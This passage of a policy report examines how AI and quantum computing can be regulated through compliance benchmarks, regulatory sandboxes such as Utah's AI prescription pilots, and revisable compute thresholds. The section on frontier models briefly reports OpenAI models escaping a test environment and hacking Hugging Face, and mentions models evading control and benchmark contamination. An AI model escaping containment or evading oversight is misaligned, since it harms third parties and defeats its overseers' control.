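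The average of 0.53 hides this weakness. The researchers then averaged robustness with resistance to cyberattack, which gave Mistral-7B 0.40 for the whole principle. Averaging the principles gave it an overall score of 0.72. The researchers chose to weight everything equally because the Act does not rank its requirements, but this choice let near-perfect marks for privacy and harmless content make up for poor robustness.

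Missing tests can distort the comparison too. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 0.81 for robustness, apparently well behind GPT-4 Turbo, but the researchers had Claude results for only two of the five tests. On those two, both models scored about 0.82.

### What the 2024 tests could not measure

The researchers tested 12 models, nine open and three closed, and the overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are out of date, but the gaps in the tests are still relevant.

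Every model scored a perfect 1 for protecting personal data. The researchers lacked the training data for most of the models, so they checked whether each would reveal email addresses from a public dataset that its developer may never have used. The scores mainly show that the test was too weak to find anything. INSAIT acknowledged at the launch that privacy and copyright were hard to benchmark and suggested refining the regulation to make testing easier. Every model also scored 0 for traceability, because none came with a watermark to identify its text as machine-made.

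The researchers found no adequate test for two requirements, explainability and corrigibility. A language model will give reasons for an answer if asked, but they may not be the real ones. Corrigibility, which here means how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results, has no agreed technical definition and depends heavily on the rest of the system. The other four requirements without benchmarks called for forms or summaries, such as a record of the energy used in training.

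COMPL-AI derives no technical requirements from the principle of human oversight, because that principle concerns how people use a system. A hiring tool built on a model with excellent benchmark scores could therefore still violate the Act if nobody checks its rejections.

Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the models fully complied with the Act, mainly because developers disclosed too little about training. They also warned that COMPL-AI is not an official audit and that its scores cannot be used to determine compliance until standards exist.

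### Later versions and other attempts

The COMPL-AI team has since rebuilt its software to run on Inspect, a free testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the project's code page, *COMPL-AI*, by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI. According to the EU portal Interoperable Europe, Inspect separates the test questions, the procedure for putting them to a model and the method of scoring the answers, which makes it easier for others to repeat a test.

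The team has added harder questions because newer models had mastered some of the old ones or may have been trained on them. It also plans to cover the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The current list has no tests for privacy, copyright, watermarks or training data, but the update is unfinished and they may return. The team warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable, even on a test with the same name. A regulator would face the same difficulty, because it would have to replace old tests to keep its assessments useful, but each replacement would make progress harder to track.

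*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks with the Code's list of risky abilities and tendencies. It used language models to sort the questions, after checking the method against human judgements. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. A regulator therefore could not rely on the best-known public tests for the gravest risks. These abilities may still be measured elsewhere, since the six benchmarks were mostly general exams and developers may test privately.

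*AIREG-BENCH* (2025) uses 120 samples of technical documentation to test whether language models can match legal experts' judgements on compliance with the AI Act. A tool like this could warn a developer early about a missing document, but it would depend on the documentation being accurate.

Aithos, a non-profit foundation, went further in May 2026 and applied a pass mark. Nachez reports in *With LARA, the regulatory risk of LLMs becomes an audit artifact* that none of the 12 models Aithos tested reached its pass mark for the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, and that some broke European rules in up to 93% of cases. The pass mark has no legal standing because neither law contains one. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse PanEval*, another European testing project designed to align with the AI Act, builds on a framework from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

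Official work is less advanced. The AI Act requires the Commission to work with measurement bodies to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but no benchmark yet has legal force under it.

### Quantum volume and the risk of favouring one design

Quantum computing has a longer history of summing up a machine in one number. The best-known measure is quantum volume, introduced by IBM. To test a machine at n quantum bits, or qubits, the tester runs random programs that are n steps long. In each step, the program pairs the qubits at random and applies a random operation to each pair. An ordinary computer works out the heavy outputs, which are the results a perfect machine would produce most often. According to Quantum Computing Report, the machine passes if heavy outputs make up more than two thirds of its results, with a margin for chance. Pure noise would produce them about half the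 time.

A machine's quantum volume is 2ⁿ, where n is the largest size it passes. Quantinuum's H2 machine scored 8,388,608 in May 2025 and 33,554,432 later that year. This fourfold increase meant that it passed at 25 qubits instead of 23.

The measure has an upper limit because an ordinary computer has to calculate the correct results. *A Review and Collection of Metrics and Benchmarks for Quantum Computers* (2025) puts the practical limit at around 30 qubits. *A volumetric framework for quantum computer benchmarks* (2019) pointed out that very few useful quantum programs have as many steps as qubits.

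Random pairing also favours some designs. In trapped-ion machines such as Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios, described by Nature Asia, any qubit can interact directly with any other. In most superconducting machines, a qubit can interact only with its neighbours, so the machine needs extra operations to bring distant qubits together, and each operation adds errors. If a government agreed to buy only computers with a quantum volume above one million, it might have to reject a superconducting machine even if that machine was the best one for its calculation, which might need only neighbouring qubits to interact.

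This can happen without anyone intending it. IBM builds superconducting machines, yet Quantinuum (2025) used quantum volume, IBM's own measure, to present itself as the world leader. The ability to connect any two qubits is an advantage for many tasks, but a law that relied on quantum volume would give that ability the same weight for every buyer.

Clifford Volume is a newer measure that tries to avoid these problems. Zimborás, Portik and colleagues (2025), in *The EU Quantum Flagship's Key Performance Indicators for Quantum Computing*, developed it with three other tests for the EU's main quantum research programme. It works as follows:

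1. Choose a number of qubits, N, and draw four random operations on all N of them from a class called Clifford operations. Ordinary computers can work out the results of these efficiently, even for large N.
2. Let the maker translate each operation into whatever steps suit its machine.
3. For each operation, measure four quantities that should equal 1 and four that should equal 0, running the program at least 512 times for each.
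4. Pass the machine if all the first group stay above about 0.37 and all the second group stay within about 0.18 of zero, after allowing for chance. The averages must clear the same limits by a wider margin.

The score is the largest N that passes. Portik, Kálmán and colleagues (2025), in *Clifford Volume and Free Fermion Volume*, measured 34 on Quantinuum's H2-1. The test specifies a result and lets the maker choose how to reach it, so it should favour particular designs less, although well-connected machines can still get there in fewer steps. Ordinary computers can do the same calculations, which makes the results easy to check. The main limitation is that, for the same reason, a high score alone does not show that a quantum computer can outperform ordinary ones. Portik and colleagues therefore pair the test with a second one that uses a different class of operations.

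One researcher on both papers also works for Alpine Quantum Technologies, which makes trapped-ion computers. A legislator choosing an official test would want to know this, though it is not evidence of bias and the team has published its software for others to check. *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025) finds that quantum benchmark suites have not yet matured and converged, which is a good reason not to write any single one into law. *Systematic benchmarking of quantum computers* recommends using both hardware-neutral and hardware-specific tests.

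### Early warning and its limits

Compliance metrics are most clearly useful to developers. A company that saw Mistral-7B's reversal scores during training could look for the cause before customers depended on the model. The tests are free, and running them is much quicker than waiting for a harmonised standard. However, the COMPL-AI paper tested finished models, so it does not show that early scores lead developers to change their designs.

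Shared tests would give regulators comparable evidence, which frontier developers' self-chosen tests do not. The regulator or an independent laboratory would need to run the shared tests. *Quantum Computer Benchmarking* (2025) notes that measured quantum volumes often fall below the figures manufacturers report. *Defining Standard Strategies for Quantum Benchmarks* (2023) explains that a company can inflate its score by repeating the test until it passes by luck, because the programs are random. An official test would therefore have to limit the number of attempts.

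Developers can also train a model on the test. Prandi and colleagues cite OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-4's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks. A regulator could keep its questions secret, but then developers could not use them for early warning. It could get some of both benefits by publishing practice questions and holding back a separate set for the official test, though it would have to keep writing new questions.

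Even an honestly obtained score may be a poor guide to how a model performs in use. COMPL-AI's typo test uses exam questions, whereas hiring software processes CVs, and an employer may add filters or human checks that change the outcome. Prandi and colleagues also cite research showing that high marks on safety tests often reflect a model's general ability more than specific safety work. A regulator relying on these scores might therefore reward companies for building larger models. Finding out whether the scores predict harm would require comparing them with complaints and errors after release.

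### Who should set the pass mark?

The 2024 results show how much can depend on the pass mark. If the law had required 0.80 for robustness, only GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both closed models, would have passed. At 0.70, seven of the 12 models would have passed, including four open ones. More accurate measurement could not show how much robustness is worth giving up to keep open models on the market.

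The same is true of harm to individuals. Suppose hiring software processes 100,000 applications and would change its decision on 1% of them if the applicant had phrased the same facts differently. Whether those 1,000 cases are acceptable depends on who the applicants are, whether they can appeal and how inconsistent human recruiters would have been. Clifford Volume's limit of 0.37 is easier to leave to experts, because it is a convention based on how errors build up and nobody is wronged when a machine misses it.

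Developers know their systems best but benefit from a low pass mark. Researchers and foundations can propose a pass mark, but they have no public mandate. A standards committee has the expertise to define the test, but the people affected have little say in its decisions. A legislature has the authority to choose the pass mark, but a number fixed in a statute could be out of date within a year or two as models and tests change.

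It would therefore make sense for the legislature to decide which harms matter, a public authority to set pass marks for each use, and experts to design the tests and report their margins of error. The legislature would name the authority, which would consult the people affected and publish its reasons before setting the marks. In the EU, the Commission could set the marks through common specifications, though it has said it has no plans for any on high-risk AI.

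EU rules on car emissions already separate the limit from the test. Parliament and the Council set the limit for nitrogen oxides in law, while technical rules describe how to measure them. This arrangement also carries risks. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the laboratory test and reduced emissions only during it. The Commission then introduced road tests in which cars could exceed the legal limit by a set margin. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to loosen a limit the legislature had set. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities were not entitled to sue, leaving open whether the Commission had that power.

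Regulators can also use a metric without a pass mark. They could require developers to publish results on the same tests and explain any low score. A low score would then be a warning sign, like a ratio below 0.80 in US hiring. This would give less protection than a firm limit, but a flawed test would do less damage, and the published results would help whoever later sets a pass mark.

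## Regulatory sandboxes: UK finance, Spain, Utah and the EU

A regulatory sandbox lets a regulator see on a small scale what happens when real people depend on a system's answers, before it writes permanent rules. Benchmarks show only how the system handles test questions. A sandbox can start before any technical standard exists, but the regulator usually needs legal power to relax a rule for the test.

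### From application to exit report

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first sandbox in November 2015 and admitted its first firms a year later. In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) describe how the FCA's scheme works and count more than 50 countries that have followed the UK.

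1. A firm applies with a testing plan and safeguards for its customers.
2. The FCA selects firms that offer a genuine innovation, would benefit UK consumers and need its help.
3. A case officer helps the firm design the test and complete the paperwork for authorisation.
4. The firm serves a limited number of customers for six months and reports to the FCA regularly.
5. The firm submits a final report and leaves. It can then apply for permanent authorisation.

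Later schemes keep most of these steps but differ in how they treat existing law. Some only give guidance, so participants must still obey every rule that applies to them. Others suspend particular rules. The AI Act's sandboxes fall in between, because the Act's duties remain in force but authorities agree not to impose certain fines.

| Scheme | What participants get | Effect on existing rules |
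|---|---|---|
| UK FCA | Case officer and limited authorisation | Most apply, but the FCA can relax some of its own |
| Spain's AI sandbox | Guidance on the AI Act's high-risk duties | All apply |
| AI Act sandboxes | Guidance and an exit report | All apply, with protection from some fines |
| Utah | A signed agreement with the state | The state does not enforce named rules |
| US SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Temporary waivers | Agencies could waive federal regulations |

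### What the UK study measured

By July 2019, the FCA had accepted 118 of the 375 applicants to its sandbox, in five groups. One of its aims was to help these firms raise money, since investors are wary of start-ups whose legal position is unclear.

Cornelli and colleagues tested whether it did by comparing firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. The FCA eventually accepted all of these firms, so the study did not compare accepted firms with rejected ones. It followed the 56 firms that had enough data, quarter by quarter from 2014 to mid-2019, and adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for market-wide changes.

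Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital than those still waiting, or roughly $700,000 for an average-sized deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. The increase in capital was almost the same compared with similar firms that never entered. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of those similar firms.

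Smaller and younger firms gained the most, and much of the extra money came from foreign and first-time investors, who probably knew the least about the firms. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less. These patterns suggest that supervision reassured investors and that guidance replaced some expensive legal advice.

The study has limits as evidence that the sandbox caused firms to raise more money. Firms did not enter at random, and some may have delayed raising money until the FCA accepted them. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, so the 15% figure is sensitive to how the analysis handles those zeros, although other methods gave similar results.

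More fundamentally, the study measured capital, not consumer safety, and a supervised firm could reassure its investors while still selling a bad product. The study came too early to assess the effects on consumers, and the FCA does not insure sandbox customers against losses.

### Spain's rehearsal for the AI Act

Spain set up its AI sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, nine months before the AI Act entered into force. The decree used a late-2022 draft of the Act as its working text and limited the scheme to 36 months. In April 2025 the government chose 12 high-risk systems, in areas including biometrics, employment and essential services.

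The providers were not exempt from existing law and remained liable for any damage. With help from officials and advisers, they tried to meet the Act's high-risk requirements before these became compulsory, and then assessed their own compliance.

In December 2025 AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, published 16 guides developed through this work. They include checklists and cover subjects such as risk management, human oversight, data and accuracy. CEN and CENELEC did not adopt their first harmonised AI standard until seven months later, and their standards on most of these subjects are still unfinished.

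Spain's experience shows that a sandbox can produce practical advice before standards exist. But the guides are not binding, and following them gives no presumption of conformity. A company may have to redo some of its work when the European standards arrive. The guides also give general advice and do not record how the 12 systems performed, so other companies cannot easily tell which recommendations came from problems in the trial and which from officials' reading of the law.

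### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah goes further than Spain because it suspends rules. Its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign an agreement with a company only if the agency that regulates the company's field signs too. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers one company and one product for up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by a year each time. The state now has five health pilots.

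The first was with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The list of drugs it can renew has included 192 for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis first published in *JAMA Health Forum*. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines and whether the drug still works. It sends complicated cases to a doctor, and it cannot prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

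Before the pilot, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases. The study was limited support for the pilot because Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote it and urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription.

Utah's FAQ is more reassuring than its contract about who answers for mistakes. The FAQ describes a licensed physician as responsible for every prescription and professional licensing standards as "untouched". But in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the licensing division agrees not to enforce certain conduct rules against a physician who merely lends their name to an AI renewal. Patients can still sue, but the state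 has given up one way of disciplining the physician for that act.

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and urged the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The medical board has since formed a working group that reviews new proposals with the AI office.

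### Early results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI passed the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reports. So for every 100 requests, the AI recommended about six or seven renewals that the reviewer did not fully support.

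How serious the disagreements are depends on the cases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, describes their risks as generally mild and the system as overcautious. It also reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But the sample was small, and the physicians who reviewed the cases worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent evaluation.

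Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure of safety, because doctors can be wrong and often disagree with each other. Legion Health, which runs a separate Utah pilot for psychiatric prescriptions, must exceed 98% agreement over its first 250 requests, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. That allows at most four disagreements. If doctors reviewing such cases agreed only 91% of the time, even a good system would probably fail. A better test would also track whether patients suffered avoidable side effects or ran out of medicine.

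The pilot has already led to changes. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could move to lighter review, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines, so a good record on common blood pressure tablets no longer counts towards a riskier group. The company also had to remove butalbital and flecainide from its list. Regulators might not have thought of these changes if they had written a general rule at the start.

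### Acne treatment by AI

Utah, which had already allowed AI to renew prescriptions, let an AI from Nolla Health issue new ones on 5 October 2026. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the pilot as one of three new ones that could eventually operate without human review. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

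Patients give their medical history and upload photographs of their face. The AI assesses the acne and chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments, but it cannot prescribe pills. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The table combines the state's rules with patient numbers from KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

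| Stage | Patients | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | About the next 500 | Physicians check prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Physicians check a sample of at least 10% each month |

Moving to the second stage also requires at least 95% agreement with the physicians and no "missed hard stops", which are cases the AI should have blocked but did not. A serious incident at any stage sends the pilot back to full human review.

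The patient numbers are small for detecting rare errors. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with 3% of patients, it would have about a 5% chance of treating the first 100 without making one. If only ten of those patients had a condition that should stop the AI, "no missed hard stops" would mean only ten correct decisions. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps, but patients using their own phones may take worse photographs or leave out something important.

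This may be an acceptable risk for mild acne, because most mistakes would cause irritation or delay and a doctor could correct them. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes eventually to treat patients as young as 13. The current pilot excludes patients that young, so it cannot show whether treating them would be safe.

Utah also cannot waive federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software, and Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

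### The AI Act's rules for sandboxes

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox, either alone or jointly with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley.

A provider and the national authority first agree on a plan. The authority advises on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and can stop the test if a serious risk can't be reduced. At the end it writes an exit report, which the provider can use as evidence of compliance. Other authorities must take the report into account, but it doesn't replace the conformity assessment.

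The provider remains liable to anyone the test harms, but it cannot be fined under the Act for breaches during the test if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the test and gave guidance.

Article 58 leaves the detailed procedures to the Commission, which published draft rules in December 2025. Small companies and start-ups will normally be able to take part for free.

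Under Article 59, a sandbox participant may reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, transport or public administration. A hospital group could, for example, use old patient records to train software that detects disease. It would have to show that anonymous or artificial data would not work, keep the records in a separate, protected environment, and delete them afterwards. The work must not lead to decisions about those patients.

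Article 60 covers real-world tests outside a sandbox. A provider of hiring software could test it on actual applicants for up to six months, extendable once by the same length. It would need an approved plan and normally the applicants' informed consent, and the employer would have to be able to reverse or disregard the software's recommendations. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but they must not harm the people involved.

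The number of member states that already have a working scheme depends on what counts as one. Spain built its sandbox around the AI Act. Data protection authorities in France, Denmark and Luxembourg have also run sandboxes for AI projects, but these advise mainly on privacy law. The extra year suggests that many governments were not ready to offer the full service the Act requires.

### Proposals in Britain and the United States, and quantum testbeds

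In October 2025 the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would extend sandboxes from finance to the rest of the economy. It would let companies test AI under temporarily modified rules in areas such as health care and transport. The government asked for views on whether to run the lab centrally or leave it to individual regulators. It also promised not to relax protections such as fundamental rights and workers' rights. Ministers cannot set aside an act of Parliament without legal authority, so a lab with broad powers would need legislation first.

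US Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's briefing *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Ten years is long for an experiment, since the FCA's tests last six months and the product being tested could be replaced many times in a decade. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have set up their own schemes.

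Existing quantum testbeds serve a different purpose from regulatory sandboxes. The UK's National Quantum Computing Centre, for instance, hosts prototype machines from several companies so that researchers can compare designs, but no regulator relaxes rules there. Kop has proposed regulatory sandboxes for quantum products, but waivers would be of little use while so few laws apply specifically to these products. A sandbox that offers guidance would be more useful, perhaps for a quantum sensor that scans patients and must already comply with medical device law.

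### The case against sandboxes

Regulators tend to admit products that are easy to test. Nolla's exclusions sensibly protect patients, but they leave out many of the people an ordinary clinic would see. Good results would justify using the AI for adults with mild acne, but a careless legislature might treat those results as proof that AI can prescribe in general. Utah addresses this by moving in steps and demanding more evidence as the risk rises. That works only if each new group of patients gets its own full test, as each of Doctronic's groups of medicines now does.

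A regulator may also become attached to the companies it has chosen, because admitting that a pilot failed would mean admitting that it chose badly. The FCA picks firms it expects to benefit consumers, and Utah's office has a duty to encourage innovation as well as to protect the public. Cornelli and colleagues suggest that acceptance into a sandbox may work as a stamp of approval. Utah's agreement with Doctronic reduces this risk by forbidding the company to advertise its participation without permission. Independent evaluators are a stronger safeguard, provided that the company cannot choose them or block their findings.

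People in the test bear risks so that others can learn. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state, and Nolla's patients can ask for a doctor at any hour. But patients with no affordable alternative may accept terms they would otherwise refuse. Supporters can point out that waiting can also do harm, since people who can't get an appointment may stop taking necessary medicine. Agreement rates don't measure how much the pilot helps such people. To find out, Utah would need to compare the pilot's patients with similar patients who use ordinary services.

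Places are also scarce. Spain took 12 systems, and Utah has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals. Companies that get in receive individual advice and perhaps easier access to investors, which gives them an advantage over competitors. Regulators make this fairer when they publish what they learned, as Spain did with its guides.

Publication is often the weakest part of a sandbox. The FCA does not name the firms it rejects, and under the AI Act an exit report becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree. National authorities must publish annual reports or summaries of them, but these may omit the details another company would need. Norway's data protection authority shows that more openness is possible by publishing a report on each project in its AI sandbox. Utah publishes its agreements and has released some early results. It could also publish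 the number of patients, every type of serious error and the evaluators' full reports without revealing anyone's medical records.

Utah is considering several permanent models for medical AI, including supervision by physicians, a licence with a "digital residency" and a system based on clinical trials. The pilots could help it choose between them. If it only renews each agreement until the time limit runs out, a few companies will have had an exemption, but the state will still lack a general rule.

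### Can a sandbox hold a frontier model?

Sandboxes work best when a regulator can limit harm by limiting the number of participants. A wrong acne prescription mainly affects the patient who joined the pilot, but a frontier model could help a single user attack thousands of strangers, even in a sandbox capped at 500 users. The model may also affect outsiders without any user intending it, as when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

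Small trials are also unlikely to reveal rare disasters. Even if 500 people used a model without a serious incident, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 170 users. That rate might be tolerable for a harm like skin irritation, but not for help with a biological weapon or for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

The most dangerous abilities therefore need testing on isolated computers before any public trial, with strict control of the model's weights and its connections to the outside world. This is closer to a secure laboratory than to the FCA's scheme. However, a model without real websites, users and tools may behave differently from one in ordinary use. Developers can make the tests somewhat more realistic by giving access to a few vetted users first, but that does little against theft of the weights or a model that evades control.

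A sandbox suits a particular use of a frontier model better than the model as a whole. A hospital could test whether the model writes accurate discharge letters, with a doctor checking each one, even if the trial could not cover all the model's other abilities. The Omnibus takes a similar approach and provides for an EU-level sandbox under the AI Office. Cooley says the law creates the sandbox, while Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, says only that the AI Office may create one. The sandbox would be for certain AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and would not be a way to approve the underlying model.

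The AI Act's protection from fines would also be harder to justify for the model itself. A start-up may need that protection before it will ask a regulator for advice. The largest developers already have lawyers and capital, and the risk of a fine is one of their few reasons to tell the AI Office about a problem they would rather keep private.

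## Laws built to be revised: compute thresholds, delegated powers and expiry dates

Unlike sandboxes, which let regulators learn before they write a permanent rule, adaptive law lets legislators write the rule first and correct it later. The main example in frontier AI is the training-compute threshold, which the EU and California use to determine which models and developers their strictest rules cover. The threshold suits a fast-moving technology only if somebody updates it.

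### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. For a large language model of the standard design, developers can estimate it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it.

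Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but about a third of California's 10²⁶. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let developers estimate training compute from their hardware. They multiply together the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed achieved. At half their top speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30%, so a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ could still be above the threshold.

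Compute has the advantage that developers know early how much a model will use, whereas they can test its abilities only once it exists. They plan and pay for a training run in advance, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, even if training has not finished.

### Why the number ages

Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take 10²⁵ in 2026 and half that in 2027, which is below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, developers keep buying more chips, so models well behind the leaders also exceed the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU's figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within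 months.

These two trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. A legislature worried about a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, should lower it as training becomes more efficient, while one that wants to cover only the leading models should raise it. The AI Act is closer to the second aim, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. California's law is closer to the first, since it is about specific catastrophes.

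Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, creates another gap. The EU guidelines count the operations the larger model performs to write the training text, unless that text is public, but not the compute used to train the larger model. For example, training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If a 400-billion-parameter model wrote one trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, that adds 0.8 × 10²⁴. The total is about a quarter of the EU threshold, however powerful the larger model is. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

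Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer. That takes more computing with each use, but none of it counts as training. If two companies ran identical models, one for a few seconds per question and the other for hours, both models would fall on the same side of the threshold.

The EU has a partial remedy. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It appointed the panel's experts only in June 2026, ten months after the duties began, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most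 advanced. It cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

### Who can change the threshold

| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | None reported |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | State legislature | None reported |
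| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, with other criteria | Government, by amending a decree | None reported |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Commerce Department | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |

In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that to six. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

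The Commission has been slow to use this power, and a quick procedure makes little difference while the institution in charge is undecided. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to a change. By contrast, the Digital Omnibus, which needed the approval of both Parliament and the Council, went from proposal to law in just over eight months.

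California's legislature kept the power to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change them, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

### Reviews, expiry dates, grace periods and modules

A review clause requires someone to reconsider a law but leaves it in force. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires the Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission can add high-risk uses by delegated act, but banning another practice requires new legislation.

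A law with an expiry date ends unless legislators renew it. Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024, which created the office that runs the state's sandbox, was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027. The expiry date meant they had to decide whether to keep a new and unusual agency, though the renewal alone does not prove that they examined its results closely.

A grace period lets duties begin before penalties do. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the science ministry said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Companies can use that time to find out what officials expect. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), so the grace period probably matters most to start-ups. The EU wrote a similar year into the AI Act itself for providers of general-purpose models, and it ended on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect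 AI models, block market access*). Companies could plan around that date, but South Korea's "at least a year" has no fixed end.

Modular legislation divides a law into parts that can start or change separately. The table shows how the AI Act does this, using dates from the Omnibus and *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| Part of the AI Act | Start |
|---|---|
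| First banned practices | February 2025 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; most transparency duties | August 2026 |
| New bans on sexual imagery; machine-readable marking for generators already on the market | December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems embedded in products | August 2028 |

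This structure let legislators postpone the high-risk rules without delaying the rules for frontier models. But the parts rely on some of the same institutions, and a part can take effect before anyone is ready to enforce it. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national authority would be their contact point for supervising the Act.

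### Malta's voluntary certificate

Malta set up a certification scheme in 2019 and let other authorities decide when to make it compulsory. Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) describe the scheme in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Three of them held senior posts at the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which runs it, so they are well informed but not independent.

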